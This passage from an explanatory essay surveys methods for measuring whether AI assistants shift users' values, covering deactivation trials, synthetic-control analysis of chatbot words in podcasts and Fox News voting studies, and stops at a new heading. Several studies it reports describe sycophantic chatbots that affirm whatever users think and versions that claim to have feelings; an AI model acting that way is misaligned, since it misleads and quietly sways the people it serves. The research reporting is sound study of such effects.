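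There is no equivalent minimum. If 300 members discussed growth with the assistant and then switched, all of them might have switched anyway. A transcript in which Marta writes "that changes my mind" identifies an argument and a date, and is good evidence that the assistant influenced her that evening, but it can't show what she would have concluded from the newspaper the next morning. Her logs also don't cover what reached her through other people. In a further test by Röttger and colleagues, 8,798 readers were more persuaded by AI-assisted writing when the AI distorted it more. If a neighbour's AI-assisted letter convinced Marta, she would name the neighbour, and her own logs would have no record of it.

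The blocs would also need the developer's cooperation, and the developer has a stake in the result. In *Who's in Charge?* the first two authors worked at Anthropic, the conversations were with Anthropic's product, and Anthropic's models did the rating. The paper did report findings unflattering to the company, and its prompts and rating scales are public, so other developers can repeat the analysis on their own users. But outsiders can't rerun it on the original conversations. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, which is why the team's look back over the year had to use conversations that users had rated. A bloc that first asks for logs after two years may find that the ones it needs have been deleted, so the two sides should settle who will keep the logs, and which outside analyst may read them, when they sign the agreement.

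## Weeks of ordinary use: assigning people to use or give up AI

The blocs' logs could show what members asked the assistant, but not what they would have thought without it. Persuasion trials make that comparison, but only for one short conversation with an AI that argues a case. The experiments closest to the bloc's two years of asking for advice randomly assign people to use AI or give it up for several weeks.

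Researchers study the effects of weeks of ordinary AI use with two kinds of trial. In an adoption trial, they assign people to use a chatbot regularly and compare them with people who use a different one or none, to see how the first weeks affect newcomers. In a deactivation trial, they recruit people who already use AI and pay some of them, chosen at random, to stop, to see how going without it affects established users. Adoption trials get harder to run each year because people who have never used a chatbot are becoming scarce and may be unusual in other ways.

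### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early adoption trial run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, none of which is a value or a political attitude.

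Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but also socialising slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both results, because every group used a chatbot. The trial shares this weakness with the bloc's two surveys. The people who chatted longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how long to chat, and some might have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly.

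In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did measure some beliefs. Their 2,028 participants, sampled to match the UK census, each talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team made the versions by adjusting the model's internal calculations. They ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like a friend. Some participants discussed personal matters and others discussed UK policy.

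After a month, users of the friendlier and colder versions did not differ detectably in emotional or social health. But on 100-point scales, users of the friendlier versions scored 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and can feel things such as pleasure and pain, and 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. In that study, the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on either measure. Kirk and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI in general change only with repeated contact. That seems plausible, though they did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty.

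A belief about AI consciousness isn't a value, but it could affect how much moral weight people think AI deserves. Wanting more AI companionship is closer to what worries Carroll and colleagues, since a system that makes its users want more of it will also get higher ratings from them.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic AI, which habitually affirms whatever its users think. In their three-week trial, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. A person's choice of adviser affects which arguments they hear, though neither outcome is itself a political view. If Marta now takes her doubts about the reservoir to an assistant that agrees with her, she may never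 hear what her sister thinks.

### Two weeks without one

Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran the main deactivation trial of AI assistants between May and July 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day.

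Having the control group give up AI for a single day means that everyone gives something up, which makes the two groups' experience of the study more alike. If the control group had carried on as normal, its members would have known that they were the comparison and would have had less reason to keep answering surveys.

A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from phones. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the team also asked participants whether they had broken the rules.

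Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for fourteen days than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change detectably. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day.

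Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the team suspects that they had been taking small requests for help to AI instead of to other people. In 8% of the written comments, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Others mentioned having more free time or being more attentive in conversation, and in 42% of comments people reported little or no change.

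Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This could mean that the effects of AI last, or that the fourteen-day group never fully went back to using it. They said they were using it less than the control group, although the ChatGPT records some of them shared did not show a reliable difference.

The effect on loneliness is a third of the size the trial was designed to detect, so the result needs repeating. Dropout was also uneven, as 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group. If the people who left the control group mostly had busy social lives, the group would look lonelier than it was. The team reweighted the data to allow for the uneven losses and got similar results, but reweighting can only correct for measured differences.

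Zhao and colleagues did not ask about political views or values. Their most relevant result for the blocs is the change in whom people talked to, because an assistant might influence a group's values by replacing conversations among its members, without arguing for any view.

### What happened when people gave up Facebook

Researchers have studied political attitudes by having people give up a technology, but with social media rather than AI. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did knew less about the news, but they were happier and their political views were less polarised.

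A much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election did not find the same effect on polarisation. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024) worked with Meta, the owner of both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Effects on polarisation, trust in the election result and turnout were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not pass the team's own test for a reliable finding.

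The large Facebook sample makes the 2020 figures more precise. The trials' results might also differ because of the election, since people may be harder to sway during a presidential campaign. The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about one in 200 both agreed to take part and was willing to deactivate their account for the money offered. People who cannot imagine leaving a platform stay out of such trials, and they may be the people it influences most.

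Another trial suggests that having people stop using a technology is a poor test of how earlier use affected them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. One showed posts from accounts they followed in chronological order, and the other showed posts chosen by X's algorithm. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, and the share who prioritised issues that Republicans stress by 4.7 points. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views.

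A likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm led newcomers to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds even without the algorithm. The two groups had chosen different settings before the trial, so they may also differ in how easily they change their minds. But if the followed accounts are the reason, a trial that only switched the algorithm off would wrongly suggest that it had never had an effect. An AI assistant could have a similar lasting effect. If it recommended a pro-growth newsletter to Marta last year, she could still be reading it during two weeks without AI.

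Neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party. Seven weeks of using the algorithm changed opinions about current events and policy priorities, but apparently not the more stable commitments behind them.

### The trial that nobody has published

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have assigned people to weeks of ordinary chatbot use and then compared their politics or values with those of a group without AI. Two shorter experiments come close. In one, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) exposed some of 1,041 working-age British adults to generative AI online. These participants became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers were studying how AI affects people's sense of economic risk, so the result suggests that using AI can change political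 attitudes even when the aim is not to persuade. One online session cannot show whether the effect lasts.

In the other experiment, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers tested UK adults before and after they looked into political topics using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both methods raised political knowledge about equally. Searching is a more realistic comparison than no AI at all, because people in the bloc who could not ask an assistant about reservoirs would probably have searched the web.

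The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* describes a six-month trial of 600 to 900 adults. One group would have no access to the chosen chatbot, a second would use it however they liked, and a third would use a version instructed to present several perspectives. The proposal makes two rival predictions. A sycophantic chatbot might make people's views more extreme by repeating those views back to them, or a balanced one might moderate their views by exposing them to counterarguments. To detect the first effect, researchers would need to measure how far apart people's views were, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

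### When people don't do what they were assigned to do

In a trial lasting months, many people will not follow their assignment. Some of those given the assistant will ignore it, and some of those without it will use another one. Suppose researchers offer an assistant to a random half of 2,000 members of a bloc. A year later, 46% of those offered it and 43% of the others put growth first. The 3-point gap is the effect of being offered the assistant, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect.

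However, only 70% of the people with the offer used the assistant, and 10% of the people without it borrowed someone else's login. Since the computer picked the groups at random, the same kinds of people should appear in both. Out of every 100 members, about 10 would use the assistant with or without an offer, 30 would never use it, and 60 would use it only if they got the offer. The offer made no difference to the behaviour of the first 40, so the whole gap must come from the other 60. If the overall gap is 3 points, the average effect on those 60 must be

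3 / (0.70 − 0.10) = 5 points.

In general, the effect of using the assistant equals the effect of being assigned to use it, divided by the difference in use between the two groups.

The division rests on two assumptions. The first is that the offer affects people's answers only through their use of the assistant, which would be false if, for example, the invitation itself mentioned the benefits of growth. The second is that nobody uses the assistant only when researchers don't offer it. Even if both hold, the 5 points describe only the people whose behaviour the offer changed. The trial does not measure the effect on the 10 enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway.

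Researchers compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the assignment, because people who choose to use the assistant may differ from those who don't. They then divide the difference in the groups' average outcomes by the difference in the shares that used the assistant. This estimates the effect on people whose use depended on their assignment.

In the AI deactivation trial, 81% of the fourteen-day participants who completed the final survey had fully complied. Dividing the 0.10 fall in loneliness by 0.81 gives about 0.12 for people who gave up AI completely. That is probably slightly too high, because a participant who sent ChatGPT one message on day nine counted as breaking the rules but had still gone almost entirely without AI. Allcott and colleagues dealt with this problem in the 2020 Facebook trial by giving each person a score:

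D = (average use in the control group − the person's use) / average use in the control group.

Use here means the share of days a person was active on the platform. If the control group was active on 80% of days and a participant on 8%, the participant's score is (0.80 − 0.08) / 0.80 = 0.9. A person who never logs in scores 1, and the control group averages 0. Dividing the effect of assignment by the average score in the group paid to stop gives the effect of stopping completely.

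As AI spreads, this division becomes less reliable. If 90% of people who get the offer use some assistant and 70% of people who don't get it also use one, researchers have to divide by the difference, 0.2. An assignment effect of 1 point, with a margin of error of 1 point either way, becomes an effect of 5 points with a margin of 5. A deactivation trial avoids much of this problem because paying people to stop creates a large difference in use.

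### How small weekly effects add up

Even a precise four-week trial leaves the blocs with the question of what two years would do. The answer depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a week with the assistant moves the average member 1 point towards growth, and that 90% of the accumulated effect survives to the following week. After one week the total is 1 point. After two it is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and after three it is 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71. In general, if each week adds e points and a share r survives, the total after n weeks is

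e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

The total grows until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. With a gain of 1 point a week and 90% retention, the total stops growing at 10 points, because it then loses 1 point a week. At 50% retention, it stops at 2 points. The ceiling is e / (1 − r), where e is the weekly gain and r is the retention rate.

| Share that survives each week | Total after 4 weeks | After 6 months | After 2 years |
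|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 96% | 3.8 | 16.4 | 24.6 |

The table shows why we can learn little about years of use from month-long trials. Retention rates of 90% and 96% give almost the same total after four weeks, but after two years the total at 96% is more than double the total at 90%.

Nobody has measured how much of a change in values survives from week to week when people use AI repeatedly. The closest evidence is on how long the effect of a single persuasive conversation lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect was left after a month, or roughly 80% surviving each week. In the later trials, 14% was left after about ten months, or nearly 96% surviving each week. The fading seems to slow over time, so no single weekly rate fits both figures.

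If even part of an effect fades slowly, the total can grow large. Suppose 0.6 of each week's 1 point disappears within a few weeks, while the other 0.4 fades by only 3% a week. About 35% of the effect would then be left after a month and 11% after ten months, close to what the trials found. With a new point every week, the slow-fading part alone would eventually build up to 0.4 / 0.03 ≈ 13 points, slightly more than the bloc's entire shift of 12.

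But the assumption of another point every week is probably too generous. Repeating an argument to someone it has already persuaded changes little, and the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. The beliefs about AI consciousness, by contrast, appeared after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation. The weekly gain may therefore shrink for a familiar argument about land use and grow for ideas that people need time to get used to.

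The *Talk2AI* data set (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) follows 770 Italians who talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic, such as climate change. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. These ratings could show whether people feel less influence each time, but the study has no group without AI, and the experiments with biased writing assistants showed that people are poor judges of what influenced them. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations. This was also not ordinary use, because the chatbots had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments and never let them change the subject.

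The same arithmetic applies to deactivation trials. Suppose members have used the assistant long enough to reach the ceiling, and half of them then stop for two weeks. With 50% retention, their accumulated effect of 2 points falls to 0.5, a gap of 1.5 points from the members who continued. With 96% retention, an accumulated effect of 25 points falls to about 23, a gap of 2 points. A two-week deactivation trial could barely tell these cases apart, although the assistant's total influence is over twelve times as large in the second. The gap would be smaller still if the assistant had lasting effects, as the algorithm on X seems to have had.

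To measure how much of an effect lasts after people stop using AI, researchers would have to track the effect as it builds up and then fades in the same trial. They could randomly assign people to use an assistant for six months, to use it for three months and then stop, or to never use it. Comparing the group that stops with the group that never started, at three months and again at six, would show how much of the effect survives. Comparing the six-month group with the group that never started, at the same two points, would show whether the second three months added as much as the first.

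## Chatbot words in podcasts: a comparison when everyone is exposed

Random assignment needs an unexposed group, which researchers can't form once a chatbot reaches nearly everyone, directly or through friends and colleagues. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing words instead of people. ChatGPT uses some words far more than people do and most words about as often, so the words it doesn't overuse can serve as a control group for those it does.

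Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that about a year after ChatGPT came out, he noticed himself saying "delve" more and wondered whether others were too. The study's July 2026 version covers 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk, published between January 2017 and April 2026. The team transcribed every episode with the same software, because YouTube's transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" around May 2020 that probably came from a change in transcription software. They calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained each word.

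### Building a baseline out of other words

The team needed a list of ChatGPT's favourite words that did not depend on what podcasters say. They took abstracts of scientific papers written before ChatGPT and asked OpenAI's models to polish, improve or rephrase them. A word's GPT score compares its odds of appearing in the edited and original texts:

GPT score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

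where p is the share of edited texts that contain the word and q is the share of originals. If a word appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and 55 of 1,000 edited versions, its score is ln(55/945) − ln(1/999) ≈ 4.1. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4. In science and technology podcasts, the top 1% consisted of 36 words, including "showcase", "boasts" and "meticulous".

To find comparison words that ChatGPT's release was unlikely to affect, the team kept only the half of the vocabulary with scores closest to zero. They also dropped the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people now say "delve" where they used to say "explore", "explore" has become rarer because of ChatGPT, and using it as a baseline would exaggerate the effect. From the remaining words, the team picked the 100 whose use had changed most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release.

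A computer then looked for the mix of these words that best reproduced the past of "delve". Let y be the (log) frequency of "delve" in month t, x the frequency of comparison word j, and w the weight of that word. The computer chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼₜ)²

over the months before the release, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) sets out the same formula for the general case. The two restrictions stop the mix from straying outside the range of the words that compose it.

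Suppose a word appeared in 10, 12 and 14 of every 1,000 episodes in the three years before the release. One comparison word appeared in 6, 10 and 14, and another in 14 every year. Giving each comparison word a weight of 0.5 reproduces the first word's rates exactly. If the comparison words appear in 18 and 14 episodes the following year, the synthetic control predicts 16 for the first word. If it actually appears in 24, the estimated effect is 8 more episodes per 1,000, a rise of 50%.

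The real mix for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up nearly all the rest. These words are in the mix because their combined use rose and fell with that of "delve" for six years, though they have little to do with it in meaning.

### How much more people said "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

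| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after the release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (22 to 63) | −15% (−35 to 8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to 75) | −11% (−40 to 31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to 67) | −30% (−50 to 3) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to 32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to 41) | −38% (−68 to 13) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology podcasts, where the team expected to see it first. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours, 28 grew faster than their synthetic controls in those podcasts after its release, 13 of them by more than chance would easily explain. The average extra growth was about 7% a year. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

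The frequencies of any two words eventually drift apart, so the team needed to know how large a gap arises without ChatGPT. They ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on things the event should not have affected. They treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the affected one, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the errors after ChatGPT's release with those before. If the error grows at least as much for r of n placebo words as it does for "delve", the p-value is (r + 1) / (n + 1). None of the 100 words met that threshold, so the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

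The team also repeated the test with 28 false release dates, moving month by month through the earlier years. Use of the chatbot's favourite words accelerated less at every false date than at the true one (p = 0.034). This is weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would give, because neighbouring dates share most of their data.

### From reading a word to saying it

Podcasts cannot show how a word gets from a chatbot into someone's speech, so the team also ran an experiment with 496 people, which they preregistered by publishing their plan beforehand. Participants exchanged typed messages with a chatbot to work out which of six pictures it was looking at, then described the picture aloud. Participants weren't told that the chatbot used only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms. For example, it always wrote "mug" to some randomly chosen people and "cup" to the others. After twelve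 rounds, participants spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles, then described new pictures aloud without a chatbot.

Yakura and colleagues report that use of the chatbot's words rose by 36 percentage points. When participants later chose between the chatbot's word and its synonym, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

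Because the computer chose the words at random, the result can't be explained by the chatbot using words that were already becoming more common among these participants. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism. But it measured speech minutes after the conversation, and each chatbot word had come up four times in a game that required people to describe the things those words referred to. The words were also everyday synonyms, and speakers have little reason to prefer one over another. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who reads "delve" in an email still says it in a podcast six months later.

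### What else could explain the rise

Word use was also changing for other reasons at the end of 2022. When the team looked for the words whose use had shifted most, regardless of GPT score, the steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "Gpu", "python" and "vector" rose as interest in machine learning grew. A large change at the right time is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. This is why the team chose the words by GPT score before looking at how their use had changed. Another cause could then explain the results only if it increased the use of the same odd assortment of words as ChatGPT.

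Words that aren't tied to a topic are better traces of AI influence. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports that some style words in engineering papers recently rose far more than any word linked to the biggest research trends of the past 25 years. A fashion limited to English is also unlikely to explain such increases, because *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words rose in news writing while matched ordinary words did not. However, journalists can paste in AI text, so that evidence concerns writing rather than speech.

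Another possibility is that ChatGPT picked up words that were already spreading. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, note that many of the words it overuses were becoming more common before 2022. They compared 22 million words from 17 podcasts before and after that year. Use of the words that AI overuses rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms barely changed. But they acknowledge that they had no counterfactual.

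Their results also differ from Yakura's for "crucial", which fell by 25% in their podcasts, while Yakura's team counts it among the words that gained most clearly. Both results can be right if "crucial" was already declining and then declined more slowly than its synthetic control. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura's figure, but it started from so few uses that chance could explain the rise.

#### AI-written scripts

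Speakers might have read out text that ChatGPT wrote. To exclude scripted shows, Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns during a ten-minute stretch from the middle. Three people then rated clips from 399 episodes for hesitations, repetitions and other slips common in unscripted speech. A classifier trained on these ratings sorted episodes with about 90% accuracy.

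The screen covered only the middle of each episode, so a host could read an AI-written introduction, chat freely for an hour and pass. The study counts any episode that contains "delve" even once, so one scripted sentence is enough. If 3 of every 100 science episodes would have contained the word anyway, a rise of 44% is only about 1.3 extra episodes per 100, and a modest number of AI-written introductions or adverts could account for them. The experiment shows that people can pick up words without a script, but not what share of the podcast effect arose that way.

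#### Words that spread from person to person

Many podcasters may have learned "delve" from colleagues rather than from ChatGPT. This spillover doesn't distort the estimate, because the baseline is a world without ChatGPT, so the effect includes words people picked up from it indirectly. In the team's simulation of 2,000 speakers, a chatbot that had contact with only some of them also changed the word choices of speakers who had no contact with it.

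Spillover between words is a bigger problem. If ChatGPT's release also made "arc" and "convey" more common, the synthetic control is too high and the estimate too low. If "delve" replaced them in some uses, the estimate is too high. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) proposes estimating such effects on comparison units and subtracting them. Yakura's team instead tried to choose words that ChatGPT would not affect, but acknowledges that it cannot guarantee this.

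#### Why "delve" went out of fashion

The last column of the table suggests that the rise has disappeared. The team offers two reasons: people began to avoid the word once it sounded like AI, and OpenAI's newer models stopped overusing it. In abstracts edited by GPT-3.5, the odds of "delve" were 380 times the human level, compared with 40 times for GPT-4o and 0.7 times for GPT-5. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) similarly reports that AI-favoured words in scientific papers come and go with new models.

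But "delve" also fell in sports podcasts, where it had never risen, so some of the fall may be ordinary drift. The intervals are wide, and a synthetic control fitted to 2016–2022 becomes less reliable the further it runs past the release.

### Could the same method work for values?

Anderson and colleagues worry that values could "seep in" as words do, through repeated exposure that nobody notices. The podcast study cannot settle whether this happens, because saying "mug" instead of "cup" commits nobody to anything, whereas a bloc member who puts growth first may have to defend that to her neighbours. We can still ask what researchers would need in order to look for such an effect with a synthetic control.

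They would need many more measurements than anyone has. Yakura's team had 72 monthly readings before the release, while the General Social Survey would provide three to six over the same period. With dozens of comparison items and only four readings, a computer can often find weights that fit the past by luck. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) warns against trusting a close fit over a short period, and Abadie (2021) says in *Using Synthetic Controls* that careless applications can produce misleading estimates. The two blocs had only one survey before their assistant arrived. If 40% of a bloc's members held an opinion in that survey, an equal weighting of one opinion held by 30% and another held by 50% would match it exactly, but the match wouldn't show whether support was rising or falling.

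Researchers would also need comparison values that AI does not affect, and these are hard to find. Schwartz's list has only ten basic values, leaving nine to compare with the one being studied, so a placebo test could never give a p-value below 1/10. When people rank their values, anything that raises one value must also lower another, so an effect of AI on one value would change the comparison values too. Unrelated attitudes might work better, since surveys track hundreds of them.

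A slow change would also be harder to detect. ChatGPT has an exact release date, and use of "delve" rose within months of it. If a chatbot shifts values gradually over years, the trend may have no visible bend.

### What might serve as a trace

A trace is strong evidence of a source only if it would be much less likely without that source. Suppose a bloc like this one would turn towards personal ambition with a probability of 60% if the assistant influenced it and 40% if it did not. Seeing the turn multiplies the odds of influence by 60/40 = 1.5, which moves a judge from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the assistant had repeatedly given a wrong figure for the cost of the reservoir. If members would start quoting that figure with a probability of 30% with the assistant's influence and 1% without it, seeing them quote it multiplies the odds by 30 and moves the judge from 50% to 97%.

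Ambition is a poor trace because recessions, promotions, films and friends can all encourage it. All three chatbots in Rahman's experiment pushed people that way, which would make it hard to say which model was responsible even if AI was. Several features of a chatbot's values could be more telling:

- An unusual combination. If a chatbot stresses ambition, tolerance and caution about risk in proportions that no local party, church or newspaper shares, a group that moves towards all three in those proportions is more suspicious than one that moves on ambition alone.
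- A graded response. The values that the chatbot stresses most should move most, as its favourite words did.
- Changes between versions. If an update makes the assistant stress security instead of ambition, its users should start to follow, while users of another assistant should not.
- Arbitrary details, such as a false statistic, an odd example or a distinctive way of framing the choice.

To use any of these, researchers would have to record the chatbot's profile before looking at how people's values had changed, as Yakura's team did with the GPT score. Otherwise, someone can always find a resemblance afterwards. To build the profile, researchers could put the same dilemmas to the chatbot and to human advisers, and count how often the chatbot and the advisers appealed to each value.

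Traces can also vanish, because people who learn that a phrase or an argument comes from AI may drop it, as they seem to have done with "delve", but keep the view that came with it. Even when a trace remains, it is better evidence of contact with AI than of a change in values. A member who quotes the assistant's false figure almost certainly got it from there, perhaps through a neighbour, but she may have favoured the reservoir before she saw the figure.

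## Television rollouts and the Italian ChatGPT suspension

Yakura's team compared words because ChatGPT reached nearly every podcaster at about the same time. Television spread less evenly. One town's cable company might add a channel years before the next town's did, often for reasons unrelated to the residents' opinions, so economists could compare places with and without it. They call this a natural experiment, an event that gives some people access to something and not others, much as a lottery would, without a researcher arranging it.

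### Fox News and the Republican vote

Fox News launched in October 1996 and was to the right of the other main American television news. Four years later, 37.5% of people who had watched it in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Fox News might have made its viewers Republican, or Republicans might have chosen to watch it. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) avoided this problem by comparing towns where the local cable company offered the channel with towns where it didn't, regardless of who watched.

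Each cable company made its own deal with Fox News and could carry only a limited number of channels. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. A fifth of the 9,256 towns in the study had the channel. The table shows the average Republican share of the two-party presidential vote.

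| Towns | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Fox News by 2000 | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 |
| Without Fox News | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 |
| Difference | +1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The figure in the bottom right corner, 5.9 − 7.1 = −1.2, is the difference-in-differences. On its face, Fox News cost the Republicans 1.2 points, which is an odd result for a conservative channel. But the 5.9-point rise in the Fox towns, like the change between the bloc's two surveys, is the sum of an effect and drift. The other towns changed only through drift, so subtracting their change gives

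difference-in-differences = effect + (drift in Fox towns − drift in other towns).

The method therefore recovers the effect only if the bracket is zero, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the channel. This is the parallel trends assumption. The groups may start at different levels, but nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows how the towns that had Fox News would have voted in 2000 without it.

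A raw comparison of towns with and without Fox News probably doesn't isolate the channel's effect. Towns with Fox News were about 25% larger and more often urban, and small rural towns may have swung more towards George W. Bush regardless of what was on television. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore made a series of comparisons between increasingly similar towns.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on the Republican share (pp) |
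|---|---|
| All towns, weighted by number of votes | −0.3 |
| Also adjusting for population characteristics | +0.3 |
| Also adjusting for the size of the cable system | +0.8 |
| Also comparing only within a congressional district | +0.4 |
| Comparing within a county instead | +0.7 |

The first two estimates are indistinguishable from zero. A sceptic could fairly object that an effect is not very solid if its sign depends on the adjustments. DellaVigna and Kaplan answer that parallel trends are most plausible in the last two comparisons. Among towns in the same district or county with similar cable systems, those that got Fox News had not been more Republican in 1996 and did not differ in population. Their headline estimate is therefore a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points.

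In a placebo test, towns that got Fox News only between 2000 and 2003 did not swing unusually between 1996 and 2000 (−0.01 points, give or take 0.24). This is reassuring because, if the channel had expanded into towns that were already becoming more conservative, those towns should have shown a swing before it arrived. Placebo tests on earlier elections also found no reliable difference, but their margins of error are at least half a point, which is too wide to rule out an existing trend as large as the estimated effect.

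Fox News's effect was small next to the 3.5-point rise in the Republican share across the whole sample. But DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel moved about 200,000 votes nationally, including nearly 11,000 in Florida, where Bush won by 537. The average effect also includes many people who never watched. It implies that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican audience, depending on how one counts viewers.

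### What later work did to the estimate

An earlier draft of the study had found no effect. It gave every town equal weight regardless of size, included 546 towns with doubtful data, and lacked four states. DellaVigna and Kaplan explain these differences and give good reasons for the changes, but the change in results shows how much a small effect can depend on reasonable choices.

Ten years later, *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) reported a larger problem. Better records showed that nearly 40% of the places in the control group already had Fox News by 2000. Correcting this lowered the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Putting exposed places in the control group usually makes an effect look too small, so the correction would normally raise the estimate. The drop suggests that the mistakes in the original records were not random.

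By then, almost every cable system carried Fox News, so comparing places with and without it no longer worked. Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number instead. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and Fox News's position depended largely on which slots were free when each system added it. To check that low numbers did not simply reflect local demand for the channel, they looked at satellite subscribers, who all saw the same national line-up. Satellite subscribers in areas where Fox News had a low cable number watched it no more than those elsewhere. Among people who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of a better position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

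They then built a model of how people choose news channels and how those channels change their politics. In the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The later figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that the effect grew as more people watched and the channel moved further right. An AI assistant's effect could grow in the same way, so a small effect in its first year would not show that it will stay small.

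Votes are not the same as values, but there are signs that Fox News's influence went beyond a single election. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a gain of 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News did not cover directly. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, report that the channel moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020.

### Cable television in Indian villages

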